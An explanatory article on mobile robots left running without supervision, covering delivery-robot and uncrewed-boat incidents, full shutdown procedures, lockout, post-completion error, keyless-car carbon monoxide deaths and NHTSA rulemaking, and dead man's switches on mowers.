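# Robots left running after their operator leaves: shutdown, default-off design and unclear instructions

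## What it means for a robot to be left running

A robot is left running when it can still act, nobody is supervising it, and nobody meant to leave it that way. The operator is the person who starts the robot, gives it its task and can stop it, on the spot or remotely. Usually, the operator goes away and the robot carries on, as has long happened with cars and cookers. Unlike a cooker, a mobile robot can travel away from where its operator last saw it and keep working on whatever it meets in the new place.

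More of these machines now work among the public. Serve Robotics, a Los Angeles company, launched 50 delivery robots across much of Chicago's North and West Sides, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Similar robots carry meals along pavements in Philadelphia and Miami, and uncrewed boats survey coastal waters.

An operator might start a wheeled robot clearing leaves from a public path in the morning, walk beside it for a while, say "keep going, I'll be back", and not return. By evening the leaves are gone, but the robot is still driving with its brush turning. Its battery is charged, the path joins other paths, and nobody has cancelled the order. Whether anything is wrong depends on facts that the robot's sensors may not pick up, such as whether the operator is in hospital or is watching the robot's live video on a phone.

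### Unattended by plan and unattended by accident

Many robots work with nobody beside them, and usually this is not a fault. A robotic mower that cuts the lawn on schedule while the household is out can act and has no supervisor, but its owner arranged that. The owner agreed only to the mower cutting that lawn during those hours. If it rolls through an open gate into the street, it is outside what the owner agreed to, and from then on it is left running in the full sense.

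Operators can supervise a robot from a distance. People monitor the Chicago delivery robots and can step in when complications arise, as the GRASP Lab notes. A robot that looks abandoned may therefore still be supervised. In January 2026 a Coco Robotics delivery robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami, and after about 15 minutes a train destroyed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). The company blamed a rare hardware failure, and the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) describes the robot as monitored by human safety pilots. On those accounts the robot was broken but supervised, so the problem was not abandonment and needs a different remedy.

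The definition is least precise about what counts as supervision. One employee may watch a whole bank of screens, and a robot on a screen that nobody is looking at is supervised in name only. A workable test is whether the employee would notice a problem and could stop the robot before it did harm. By that test, the path robot's operator, who checks a phone once an hour, is not supervising it.

### Three ways it happens

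An operator clearing a path might take a call, drive to the next job and forget that the robot is still running. The robot and its radio link still work, so a message to the operator's phone might well be enough to get the robot shut down.

An operator can also lose contact with a robot while still paying attention to it. For example, the robot may go behind a hill, where the tablet that controls it loses the signal and pressing stop has no effect. A reminder would not help, because the operator already knows about the problem. Whether the robot stops depends on how it is designed to respond when the signal is lost.

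A robot can also be left running because its order had no clear end. "Keep going" specifies no time, distance or condition for stopping, and "I'll be back" makes the end depend on a return that may never happen. In this case the robot can be working properly, with a good link and an operator who remembers it but assumes it stopped when the path was clean. The operator and the programmer might disagree about whether it malfunctioned, and both would have a point.

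In practice, these causes overlap. The path robot's operator gave a vague order and may then have forgotten it, or may be trying to reach the robot from somewhere with no signal. The robot receives no new command in any of these cases, so it cannot distinguish them. This is much of why the problem is hard to solve inside the machine.

### Moving, stopped, standby, off

People use "off" to mean several different things about a robot, and whether it is safe to walk away depends on which of them is true. Four states are enough to distinguish these meanings.

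| State | Condition of the machine | What can set it moving again |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Wheels, brush or other working parts are in motion | It is already in motion |
| Stopped | Motionless, but powered and with its task still active | Its own program, for instance when an obstacle clears |
| Standby | Motors idle and task suspended, with some electronics awake | A timer, a schedule or a remote command |
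| Off | Unable to move | Only a person who deliberately restarts it |

The path robot looks the same to a passer-by whether it has stopped for an obstacle, is in standby or is off. If it has stopped for a pram, it will set off when the pram moves. If it is in standby, it may set off at six the next morning. An operator who leaves it in any state but off has left it running.

A US Navy accident shows the danger of treating a machine in standby as if it were off. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel during a test at the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A Navy spokesperson quoted by DefenseScoop said the vessel received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The AI Incident Database lists the reported causes as software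 failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The crew had not left the vessel running, since they were right next to it, but it was not off as the table defines the term, because it could still receive a command and act on it.

A flat battery is an awkward fifth case. It stops the robot as surely as a switch does, at least until someone recharges it, but nobody chooses when or where the robot stops.

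### Why outdoors is harder

A factory can fence off a robot to keep people away from it, so if the operator forgets to turn it off, the likely result is wear and wasted electricity. A public path has no fence, and a robot there may not recognize the markings that people respect. The AI Incident Database lists a September 2022 case in which a video showed a Serve delivery robot rolling through a crime scene that police had taped off. In March 2026, two delivery robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, hit glass bus shelters in Chicago within days of each other, and Serve responded with software that slows its robots near shelters. A robot that nobody is watching doesn't get such corrections, so it repeats its mistake until something stops it.

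Robots and the strangers they meet can harm each other. At Arizona State University, a Starship delivery robot abruptly changed direction and knocked over a university employee, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground, according to a police report that 404 Media obtained. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that somebody in Philadelphia kicked over an Uber Eats robot around midnight on a Saturday, when it had been in the city for 18 days.

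Stopping is usually safe for a robot indoors, but it can be dangerous in traffic. The Miami robot was motionless on a railway line. Larger vehicles have the same problem. At least 100 robotaxis stopped in live traffic in Wuhan in March 2026 during a reported system failure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on their operator, Baidu.

Weather can change the job while the robot is doing it. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, from a British confidential reporting programme, describes an uncrewed boat whose managers, under commercial pressure, extended its mission despite the marine team's worries about worsening weather. The extension took the boat beyond its planned limits, and it capsized on the way back to port. The managers made a bad decision knowing the forecast, but nobody makes a new decision for the path robot, so an order given in dry weather still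 stands when the path ices over. Outdoor radio coverage is also weaker behind buildings, under trees and in dips in the ground, so the robot is most likely to lose contact with its operator where the operator cannot see it either.

### The Promobot case

In a widely reported case from June 2016, a robot got loose without its operator in Perm, a Russian city near the Urals. The company Promobot makes the human-sized wheeled robot, which gives directions and plays advertisements. Promobot's engineers were testing a system that lets the robot move by itself without collisions, and one of them left a gate open. The BBC's *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam*, citing a local newspaper, reported that the robot rolled about 50 metres to a nearby street, where its battery ran out. Video shows a traffic policeman guarding it in the middle of the road until a man wheels it away. According to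 the company's statement, which Laughing Squid published in translation, staff discovered that the robot was missing after about 40 minutes, when the engineer noticed the open gate.

If that is true, the case meets the definition, although nobody forgot to switch the robot off. The company meant it to move without control inside the site, and the engineer forgot the barrier that made this acceptable. BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* puts the robot's speed in earlier videos at about one mile an hour, at which 50 metres takes less than two minutes. So the robot would have spent nearly all of those 40 minutes standing in the road, and a member of staff who looked up every five minutes could have missed the whole journey. Enterprise's *Robot escapes from Russian lab, did not take over the world* (2016) quotes a version in which the robot had instructions to roam a room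 for an hour and then return to a set spot, and had already slipped out once that day. Those instructions had a clear time limit but did nothing to keep the robot in the room.

The accounts also conflict on much else. Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet’s Favorite Robot a Fraud?* dates the episode to 14 June and Quartz to 15 June. According to RT's *Robot escapes testing grounds, disturbs traffic in Russia*, the company's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, told a Russian news agency that an engineer had driven onto the testing ground and left the gates open. But he told Dormehl, in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, that an engineer had come into the office and forgotten to close the door. RT reports that the robot was gone for 45 minutes before anyone noticed. In most versions the battery died and the robot then stood in the road, but NDTV reports that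 it blocked traffic for about an hour before the battery died. The difference matters for safety because a robot that blocks traffic with power left could also drive off again at any moment.

Many people suspected a publicity stunt. BGR pointed out that the route had kerbs of an inch or two, that the robot's screen was lit although its battery was supposedly dead, that someone had stripped the data showing when and how the photographs were taken, and that the company's post about the escape ended with a plug for its next model. Muoio, in *A robot fled its testing site*, found it hard to believe that nobody had missed an expensive robot for 40 minutes. The company denied staging anything. Its founder told Atlas Obscura that the screen and the motor have separate batteries, that the data vanished during upload, and that the robot can climb four centimetres, which is enough for a one-inch kerb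 but not a two-inch one. In January 2019 the company announced that another robot had strayed on its way to a trade fair in Las Vegas and been hit by a Tesla, as Dezeen's *Robot run over by self-driving Tesla on way to CES* reports, and this did not help its credibility.

BGR's article acknowledges that none of this is proof. The video shows that the robot stood in the street, that police came and that someone fetched it. The evidence for the forgotten gate and the 40 minutes comes mainly from a company that gained from the story. The case illustrates how a robot could get loose, but it would be unwise to use it as evidence that robots do. The disputed detail of the screen is also useful because, if the founder was right, the policeman could not tell from a lit display whether the wheels had power.

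### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have counted how often robots are left running after their operators leave. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harms and near harms from AI systems in use. It places 18 of them under physical-world autonomy, robotics and safety, including those involving a robotaxi that entered a flooded road in San Antonio, the two bus shelters and the Navy's capsized boat. No title in the list describes a robot whose operator forgot it, lost contact with it or gave it an order with no stopping point.

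That is not evidence that such cases are rare. Atherton warns against reading the groupings as measures of frequency, because they partly reflect what the editors happened to research in those months. A robot that sweeps an empty path all night until its battery runs out also harms nobody and makes no news, so it never reaches a database of harms. If it does hit someone, the report will probably describe a collision and may not mention that the operator had left hours earlier.

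The categories these collections use do not help much either. The nearest field in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which present one of the database's classification schemes, records how autonomously the technology operated, given the degree of human oversight. It does not distinguish between oversight that the operator chose to do without and oversight that lapsed. The OECD runs a larger monitor, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards, but compiles it from news articles, so it reflects what news outlets choose to cover. Combining the sources would also be difficult because the existing databases vary in structure and detail and have no unified taxonomy, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

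So no one can yet estimate a rate, even to an order of magnitude. To make that possible, fleet owners would have to log every time a robot stayed powered on after its operator left, including the many times nothing happened.

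## How to shut a robot down, and why the last step gets skipped

To leave a robot safely, an operator has to turn it off, not just stop it or put it on standby. Pressing one button rarely does this, because the task, the motors, the schedule and the radio connections can each stay active after the others are off. The operator has to deal with each one separately.

### A full shutdown, in order

The eight steps below suit most mobile robots that work outdoors. On a simple machine one switch may do several of them at once.

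| Step | What can move the robot if the operator skips it |
|---|---|
| 1. End the task | The unfinished task, once an obstacle clears or a pause runs out |
| 2. Bring the robot to a safe place and posture | Gravity, when the motors no longer hold it up or hold it on a slope |
| 3. Remove drive power | Any command, sensor reading or software fault that reaches the motors |
| 4. Release or secure stored energy | A raised arm, a compressed spring or fluid under pressure |
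| 5. Cancel scheduled and queued jobs | A timer, or the next job in the queue |
| 6. Close remote sessions | A colleague or a program that still has a connection |
| 7. Verify the state | Whatever the earlier steps failed to remove |
| 8. Log the shutdown or hand over to a named person | Somebody who finds the robot and switches it on without knowing why it was off |

A paused robot keeps its order, so pausing a task does not end it. To end the task, the operator has to cancel the order and check that the robot received the cancellation, which may not arrive where the signal is poor.

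The operator puts a robot in a stable position before cutting the power, because cutting the power can make a machine move. A car left in gear on a slope may sit still because the idling engine pushes just hard enough to hold it, then roll when somebody reaches in and turns the engine off, according to The Safety Record's *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*, an article from a vehicle safety blog. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, therefore advises drivers to select Park before shutting down. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) quotes an Audi owner who pushed the button to turn everything off and got out with the car still in gear. It rolled, knocked the owner down and dragged them across a kerb. A wheeled robot that uses its motors to hold still on a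 hill can roll in the same way unless it has a parking brake. A legged robot needs motor power to stay standing, so the operator should make it sit or lie down before cutting the power, or it will fall on whatever is beneath it.

The control that removes drive power should work the same way whatever the machine is doing. In July 2007 a Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in California, hit another car and killed the other driver. The Camry's driver told investigators that he had pushed the power button several times. He did not know that he had to hold it for three seconds while the car was moving. NHTSA proposed that a half-second hold should shut off the engine whether the car was moving or stationary. It also proposed that once a driver had shut down a moving car, only the driver could restart it, so that fuel-saving stop-start systems could not restart it automatically. Many electronic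 devices go to sleep after a short press and turn off after a long one. If a robot works this way, an operator who presses the button briefly leaves it in standby.

A robot still holds stored energy after its motors lose power. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists the release of this energy among the hazards of factory robots. On the path robot, a raised brush might drop when the power goes off. The battery also stores energy, so an operator who wants to be sure the robot is off disconnects or removes it.

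Operators easily overlook scheduled jobs, because the schedule may be stored on a server and unaffected by anything they do to the robot. The path robot that starts at six each morning will try to start at six tomorrow if its electronics still have power, and a colleague who reconnects the battery next week may set off a job that nobody remembers. Even without a timer, a robot with two or more programs in memory can call the wrong one, with a different speed or position, and OSHA warns that maintenance staff may not be able to predict this. Remote sessions pose a similar risk, because a robot that still accepts a connection from a tablet in the van can receive a stray command. Such a command started the engine of the US Navy's test boat, which then capsized the vessel towing it.

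To check that the robot is off, the operator should try to move it from each control that could move it and confirm that it stays still. A dark screen is weak evidence because the screen and wheels can have separate power. The operator then records when and where they left the robot switched off, or tells a named person who accepts responsibility for it. Leaving the robot to the day team is not a handover if nobody on that team knows about it.

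### Lockout and unexpected restarts

Factories have a strict version of these last steps, called lockout. A worker padlocks the switch that cuts the energy supply, and keeps the key so that nobody can restore power while the worker is inside the machine. In the weaker version, tagout, the worker hangs a warning label on the switch instead. According to OSHA, US rules require these procedures during robot servicing and maintenance.

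*Friskier robots can be riskier robots* (2014), an article in the industrial safety trade magazine ISHN, describes a death at a meat-packing plant that shows why switching off one part is not enough. A maintenance technician was repairing a conveyor that had been shut off, but nobody had locked out the whole system, and the light sensors and a computer-controlled robotic platform overhead still had power. A 23-year-old machine operator came to watch and apparently stepped onto the conveyor for a better view. His foot tripped a light sensor, and the platform came down and crushed his skull. The investigator from Nebraska's labour department recommended locking out all equipment before maintenance, spot-checking that staff comply, keeping bystanders away and considering a protective grate around the platform.

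Nobody in that plant gave a command to start. The victim restarted the system when his foot triggered a sensor, and he had good reason to think the machine under him was off. ISHN describes another case, at a car-parts factory, where opening the gate of a robot's cage turned off the power sources without isolating them. An employee went in to free a jammed robot arm and tripped an electric eye. The robot arm moved, struck the employee and injected grease into his or her arm. The employer argued that lockout had been unnecessary because the robot could not move once the gate was open, which is hard to reconcile with the injury, and because anyone inside would notice somebody closing the gate.

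A second death happened in January 2001. A 29-year-old man had just changed the mould on a large injection-moulding machine and was apparently looking for tools he might have left inside it. He put his head under the frame of a robot that was still running its cycle, and the robot crushed it.

These accidents involved fixed machines, and OSHA's guide excludes mobile ones, so they don't show how often an outdoor robot restarts unexpectedly. But an outdoor robot could restart the way the first two machines did, because it has many sensors and many people walk close to it. Of the steps in the table, removing drive power does the most to prevent this, provided the switch cuts power to the motors rather than only sending the software a stop command. On a mobile robot, the closest equivalent to a padlock is a battery or isolator key that the operator takes away, and a label also helps. OSHA describes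 an accident that a lock would have prevented, in which a robot arm struck a maintenance worker's hand because another employee had accidentally tripped the power switch.

### Post-completion error

None of the eight steps is difficult, but an operator who knows them all can still walk away after the first. Psychologists call this a post-completion error, in which a person reaches the goal of a task and then forgets a step that remains. Until people reach the goal, working toward it reminds them what to do next. Afterward, their attention moves on and nothing reminds them of the remaining step. People leave the original in the photocopier after taking their copies for the same reason.

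Cash machines are the standard example of this error and its fix. If a machine pays out before returning the card, some customers take the money, which is what they came for, and leave the card. If the machine pays out only after the customer has taken the card, the customer can hardly forget it. This works without a warning or a better memory because the leftover step, taking the card, now comes before the goal of getting the money.

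The operator of the path robot wants a clean path. Shutdown comes after the path is clean, and its later steps are the most likely to be skipped because a robot that has stopped moving looks as if it has already been shut down. The man at the moulding machine may have made the same kind of error if he left tools inside after completing the set-up, though nobody can now know whether he did.

### What the car key used to do

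Car keys used to work much like the improved cash machine. A driver had to turn the key to off to remove it, and since 1991 US rules have required that the key in an automatic car come out only in Park. Drivers wanted the key, to lock the car or because the house key was on the same ring, so they had to finish the shutdown to get it. A driver holding the key indoors could be certain that the engine was off, according to *General Motors Quietly Installs Keyless Engine Shutoff*, an article from Safety Research and Strategies, a consultancy that had been pressing NHTSA to act.

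Keyless ignition removed that certainty. The driver carries a fob, a small radio transmitter, and presses a button to start and stop the engine. The car needs the fob to start, but it keeps running if the driver carries the fob away. The rule about removing the key still formally applies because NHTSA changed its definition of "key". Since 2006 the definition has included an electronic code, which can stay in the car's system after the driver leaves with the fob. A car can therefore comply with a rule against removing the key in the wrong gear even if it has no physical key to remove.

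Drivers lost several cues at once. NHTSA points out that the angle of a key in the lock showed whether the engine was on. Engines were also getting quieter. One Lexus owner told the agency of driving into an attached garage after dinner, closing the door and going to bed. A carbon monoxide alarm went off at about 2.15 a.m., and the owner found the car still running and hot to the touch. Another family had a hybrid, which is silent on battery power, and would leave it on while they carried in groceries or helped their three children. They discovered the mistake after the petrol engine started by itself and set off the detector. The hybrid case is close to a robot in standby, because the car was quiet and harmless when the family walked away and became dangerous later without anyone touching it.

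Some drivers had no carbon monoxide detector. *Deadly Convenience*, a New York Times investigation (Jeans and De Puy Kamp, 2018), describes Fred Schaub, who parked his Toyota in his Florida garage in 2017 and took the fob indoors with the engine still running. He was found dead 29 hours later. His son said that after 75 years of driving, his father believed that taking the key meant the car was off.

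### How many people have died

No US agency keeps full records of these deaths, so the totals come from private counts. Jeans and De Puy Kamp found 28 deaths and 45 injuries since 2006, using news reports, lawsuits, police and fire records, and cases that advocacy groups had tracked. Toyota and Lexus models accounted for almost half of them. NHTSA had investigated only four fatal incidents by the end of 2016. Gray (2018) reports in *Keyless Cars Can Have Deadly Consequences* that Sean Kane, founder of Safety Research and Strategies, separately counted 25 deaths. The two counts probably overlap heavily, since they draw on the same few news stories and lawsuits, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

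By June 2019, the figure being cited was 37 deaths since 2005. The Truth About Cars' *With New Technology Comes New Ways to Die* gives this figure without saying who compiled it. Some of the rise from 28 may come from a longer period or a wider search, so it doesn't necessarily mean that nine people died in a year. There appears to be no later national total, but deaths have continued. The Safety Record mentions some in Missouri, Florida and Georgia within a few months of one another, after Congress had passed a law on the subject.

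These figures probably undercount deaths, and they certainly undercount how often drivers leave a car running, because a car idling in an open car park poisons nobody and isn't recorded. The Safety Record reconstructed an internal study of the problem at the carmaker Fiat Chrysler from documents that a court had unsealed. In 2012 an engineer, Lori Rodner, gathered a team of 14 to find out why drivers were leaving keyless cars running. The team emailed employees at the company's headquarters in Michigan to ask who had done it, received 160 replies immediately, and eventually heard from more than 300 employees. The survey doesn't give a rate, because it addressed only people who had made the mistake, but it found more than 300 people at one company who had done something that the national figures record a few dozen times.

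### Warnings and alarms

In December 2011 NHTSA proposed requiring keyless cars to sound an alert outside the vehicle if the car was stationary, the fob had left it, and the engine was running or could start itself. The alert would have lasted one second and measured at least 85 decibels a metre from the car, a level the agency took from an existing rule on wheelchair lifts. It rejected a dashboard message for the related problem of cars left out of Park, because drivers ignore such messages too easily.

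The main argument for the plan was its low cost. Carmakers would need little more than new software, which Jeans and De Puy Kamp estimated would cost the whole industry less than $500,000 a year, and NHTSA reckoned that preventing one serious injury in three years would justify the expense. The agency also argued that existing alerts, such as the one that reminds drivers to take their keys, were effective, and it saw no reason why new ones should do worse. It acknowledged that it had four complaints about carbon monoxide in ten years, all reported voluntarily by owners, and that it could not estimate the national benefit. The carmakers' trade association criticised the proposal for relying on anecdotes and demanded tests of how people behave. Its criticism of the data was fair, although, as *General Motors Quietly Installs Keyless Engine Shutoff* observes, the carmakers did not seem to have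 done such tests before they introduced the keyless systems.

The evidence on actual alarms is discouraging. Rodner's team had 77 Fiat Chrysler employees rate the interior and exterior alerts of seven competing models. The Hyundai Genesis rated highest, but the team still judged its chime ineffective both inside and outside the car. Testers complained that it was too quiet and too short, that they did not know what it meant, and that they would miss it if they were in a hurry. According to testimony that Jeans and De Puy Kamp cite, Toyota's engineers noted that their cars beeped three times outside the car where Mazdas beeped six, and concluded that Toyota's warning was inadequate. Headquarters in Japan turned down their suggestions of flashing lights and a distinctive tone.

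A warning beep can also fail because the operator doesn't hear it. On 4 July 2022, in Georgia, Lee Griffin put in noise-isolating earbuds to mow his lawn, then drove his Toyota truck back into the garage and got out with the engine running. According to *Toyota 'Smart Key' Wrongful Death Lawsuit Settled*, trucks of that model beep three times in this situation, but Griffin was probably still listening to music. He died of carbon monoxide poisoning that night. Toyota argued that nobody had shown the alerts to be inadequate, and it settled with his widow on the eve of the trial.

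NHTSA never put its louder, 85-decibel alert into force, so these cases are evidence against the chimes that carmakers chose and only partly against the alert that the agency wanted. The louder alert might have alerted some of the drivers who missed a soft chime. But an alarm of any loudness sounds when the driver has finished the journey and is thinking about something else. It works only if the driver hears it, understands it and turns back.

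### Automatic shutoff

Alternatively, the car could turn itself off after idling for a set period. NHTSA considered and rejected this in 2011. The agency wrote that some drivers leave pets in the car with the air conditioning or heating on, and that some people sleep in their cars for hours. The people sleeping would have to restart the engine about every 15 minutes, and a shutdown could harm the pets.

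The advocates answered that choosing a time limit was hard, but not impossible as the agency believed. *General Motors Quietly Installs Keyless Engine Shutoff* suggests a rule limiting how much carbon monoxide an idling car may produce in an enclosed space and letting the carmaker choose the method. Its main reply is that Ford and General Motors had already done what NHTSA thought impractical. Both sold cars with automatic shutoff from the 2013 model year, while their trade association was fighting the milder rule about beeps. The Safety Record adds that NHTSA had previously treated unattended idling cars as a hazard.

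Ford's keyless cars turn the engine off after 30 minutes of idling if the fob is not inside. A 30-second countdown appears on the display first, and anyone in the car can cancel it. In General Motors' 2015 Chevrolet Tahoe, the engine stopped after one hour if the fob was outside the car and after two hours if it was inside, so a driver asleep in the seat with the fob in a pocket got the longer period.

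That design answers the objection about sleepers better than the one about pets. A dog's owner who goes into a restaurant takes the fob along, so the car cannot distinguish this from a forgotten engine, and the dog cannot cancel a countdown. Neil Borkowicz, an engineering manager at Fiat Chrysler, raised a similar objection about people in a 2013 email. He imagined his 85-year-old mother waiting in a cold car that had switched itself off, and a mother in a snowstorm with a weak battery who missed the prompt because her baby was crying. Yet he conceded in the same email that shutting the engine off was the only sure remedy, because drivers who leave it running overlook the lit dashboard, the radio, the running engine and the chimes. NHTSA and Borkowicz were describing possible harms, whereas the advocates had a list of people who had died. The objection is a reason to choose the time limit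 carefully and let occupants extend it, but a weak reason to have no limit.

Cost does not explain the delay either. In 2015 General Motors recalled its 2011 to 2013 Chevrolet Volts to add the shutoff, at about $5 a car according to its report to NHTSA. The Volt had the same fault as the family's hybrid: if a driver left it on, it ran silently until the battery ran down and the petrol engine started. General Motors at first wanted a voluntary software update because it considered customer error the main cause, but changed it to a recall at NHTSA's suggestion. Fiat Chrysler had dropped the idea of an external chime because nobody in vehicle development wanted to pay $5 for it.

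Secrecy and confusion reduced the benefit of automatic shutoff. General Motors did not tell drivers about its shutoff for years. Early versions let the engine run for up to five hours if the fob was in the car, and the owner of a 2014 Buick complained to NHTSA that his wife had twice left the engine running and it had not stopped. The second time, it burned a quarter of a tank. Many Fiat Chrysler customers, by contrast, assumed that their cars would turn themselves off, and helpline staff often agreed. The Safety Record reported mistakes in 12 of the 17 cases in which staff gave a substantive answer about how the keyless system worked. Some agents said that the car had an automatic shutoff when it did not.

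None of the published death counts separates cars with automatic shutoff from cars without it, so the case for it rests on how it works. That is still a good case, because the shutoff works even when the driver has forgotten to turn off the car. Kane told a Canadian newspaper, in a remark Gray quotes, that "engineering out the problem rather than warning about it" is the better way to reduce a hazard. Rodner's team recommended doing both, with a clear signal every time the engine stops, a reminder and an automatic shutoff. The company first introduced the shutoff in one hybrid minivan, for the 2018 model year.

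### The American rule

Congress eventually tried to take the decision away from NHTSA. Members introduced the PARK IT Act, a bill on keyless cars, in 2019, and the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021 includes its main requirement. The law orders NHTSA to require that keyless cars with combustion engines shut off automatically after idling for whatever period the government judges necessary to prevent carbon monoxide poisoning. Open Road Law Blog's *Update on the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law* (2022) explains that the law does not cover electric cars or cars with traditional keys. NHTSA had two years to issue the final rule.

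NHTSA missed the deadline. In its *Rulemaking Status Report* (December 2024), the agency told Congress that it was still researching how long a car could safely idle and what unintended consequences a shutoff might have. It planned to publish a revised proposal in summer 2025. On 25 November 2025, ten senators complained in a letter from Senator Markey's office that it had published nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* cites the December 2024 report as the agency's latest account of its progress. The delay is not unusual for NHTSA, which by 2022 had issued six of 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six of them late.

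Carmakers have meanwhile added the shutoff voluntarily, but unevenly. Toyota added it to most of its models for 2020. A Virginia man died in 2017 after leaving his Dodge running. In 2021 a federal judge ruled for Fiat Chrysler in the case, partly because the car met federal and industry standards, which did not require a shutoff. A company that waits for the rule therefore faces less legal risk than one might expect from the number of deaths, although Toyota's settlement suggests that it still faces some.

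### How far this carries over to robots

Nearly everything that makes drivers forget to turn off a car probably applies to robots too. A robot, like a hybrid car, can be on without making a sound, and shutting it down takes more steps, nearly all of which come after the operator has achieved the goal. Experience is unlikely to prevent the error, since Schaub had 75 years of driving experience. If anything, habit makes it more likely, because drivers leave the car believing they have turned it off as they have thousands of times before.

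Cars left running kill people by filling closed rooms with carbon monoxide, which an electric robot doesn't produce. A robot left on is dangerous because it can move, and counts of poisonings don't help estimate how often that will hurt someone. Automatic shutoff also carries a risk outdoors. A car in a garage is already in a safe place when its engine stops, but a robot on a timer might stop on a level crossing. The robot therefore has to reach a safe place before the timer shuts it off, and the timer's length needs the same care that NHTSA is supposed to be giving to cars.

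Alarms will probably work worse on robots than on cars. A driver who walks away from a running car has usually made a mistake, so a warning beep is usually appropriate. But operators walk away from working robots on purpose all day, and they would soon ignore an alarm that sounded every time. An operator who had already driven to the next job would not hear it anyway. A message sent to the operator's phone some time after the job was due to end avoids both problems, but someone still has to read it.

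Checklists have the least evidence behind them. The closest evidence from the car cases comes from a campaign in Palm Beach County, Florida, where the fire department handed out carbon monoxide detectors and garage signs that read "Is Your Car Off?" Jeans and De Puy Kamp report that the department recorded a 30 per cent fall in carbon monoxide incidents from vehicles between March 2016 and October 2017. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of the signs from that of the detectors or the publicity. A robot operator can also forget the checklist itself, because starting it is another step that comes after the goal has been achieved. It will help an operator who would otherwise shut down in the wrong order or forget the schedule, but not one who drives off without opening it.

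A fleet owner who wants people to finish the shutdown should require it before something they still want to do, as the old car key did. The job software could require the robot to confirm that its motors have no power before the path can be marked as finished and the invoice started. Or the robot's isolator key could be on the same ring as the van key, so that the operator has to cut the power before driving away. Either arrangement is cheap and needs no alarm. Neither helps when the operator has lost contact with the robot, or has left it working on purpose and never comes back.

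## How a machine detects that its operator has gone

A machine can detect that its operator has gone only by checking for something a present operator normally supplies, such as pressure on a lever, a tap on a button or a radio message. It stops when that signal no longer arrives. If something other than the operator supplies the signal, the machine keeps running with nobody in charge. The machine can also stop unnecessarily because the signal fails while the operator is still there, and an operator who has to restart it many times a day will try to bypass the detector.

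### Held controls

A held control, also called a dead man's switch, lets a machine move only while a person keeps acting on it. Railways and tramways became interested in it when electric traction let drivers work alone. On a steam train, the fireman could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. In a typical cab, the driver holds down a sprung handle. If the driver lets go, the handle rises, which cuts the power and applies the brakes.

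The bar across the handle of a lawn mower is the most familiar outdoor version. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015) requires a control that the operator has to keep touching for the blade to turn. When the operator lets go, the blade must stop within three seconds, even from full speed. Restarting it takes a second, separate action, so that brushing against the bar cannot start the blade. The US rule dates from 1979 and covers rotary mowers made after June 1982.

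The three-second limit came mainly from four studies of how quickly a person can reach the blade after letting go of the handle. Gee (1980) reviewed them in *Southland Mower Company et al., Petitioners, v. Consumer Product Safety Commission, Respondent*, a federal appeals court case on challenges to the rule. In data from the University of Iowa, people took between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds. The Commission's medical staff timed five people, who averaged 2.81 seconds at a casual pace and 1.79 seconds when they hurried. The campaign group Consumers Union ran 2,500 trials with 100 people in Florida. An early summary gave times of 1.66 to 4.90 seconds, but the final report gave 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and the court found no explanation for the difference. The fourth study had only preliminary results, which averaged below three seconds.

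The rule doesn't protect everybody, because a person who hurries straight to the blade can reach it while it is still turning. A consumer advocate, John Hayward, wanted a limit of two seconds or less. The manufacturers' trade association thought three seconds was too strict and argued that people hang back from a noisy machine. The court upheld three seconds, partly because faster brakes cost more and the rule only had to reduce injuries, not prevent them all. Comparing the stopping time with the time a person needs to reach the moving part is harder for an outdoor robot, because a mower's operator starts behind the handle, a second or two from the blade, while a passer-by may already be standing next to the robot's brush.

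The Commission estimated that before the rule, mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year in the United States and cut off about 9,900 fingers and toes. It expected the blade controls to prevent 46,500 of these injuries each year, saving about $165 million, not counting pain and suffering. The controls would also add about $167 million a year to what buyers paid for mowers. Later figures don't test these forecasts well. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Power Lawnmowers* estimates that emergency rooms treated some 37,000 people for mower injuries in 1986. That count leaves out anyone treated elsewhere and may include people hit by thrown stones. Many mowers in use that year were also older than the rule, since a mower lasts about eight years.

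### Tying the control down

A control that the operator must hold down responds to pressure, which a zip tie can supply as well as a hand can. In the forum thread *How Do You Guys Override The Deadman "Switch"?*, two mower owners, slomo and orionengnr, describe using ties this way. One keeps the mower running while bagging the clippings and complains of hand cramps from holding the lever. The other slides a loose tie up the handle to hold the bar and down again to stop the engine, and does this on five mowers. Two posts don't show how common the habit is, but at least one manufacturer expected it, because the *6201713 owners manual* warns owners not to tie the bar to the handle.

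Leaving a mower running while bagging grass is dangerous because the operator has let go of the handle and may be working close to the blade. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, when wet grass jammed the chute of an older mower, owners often left the engine running to avoid restarting it and cleared the grass by hand, and many had fingers amputated.

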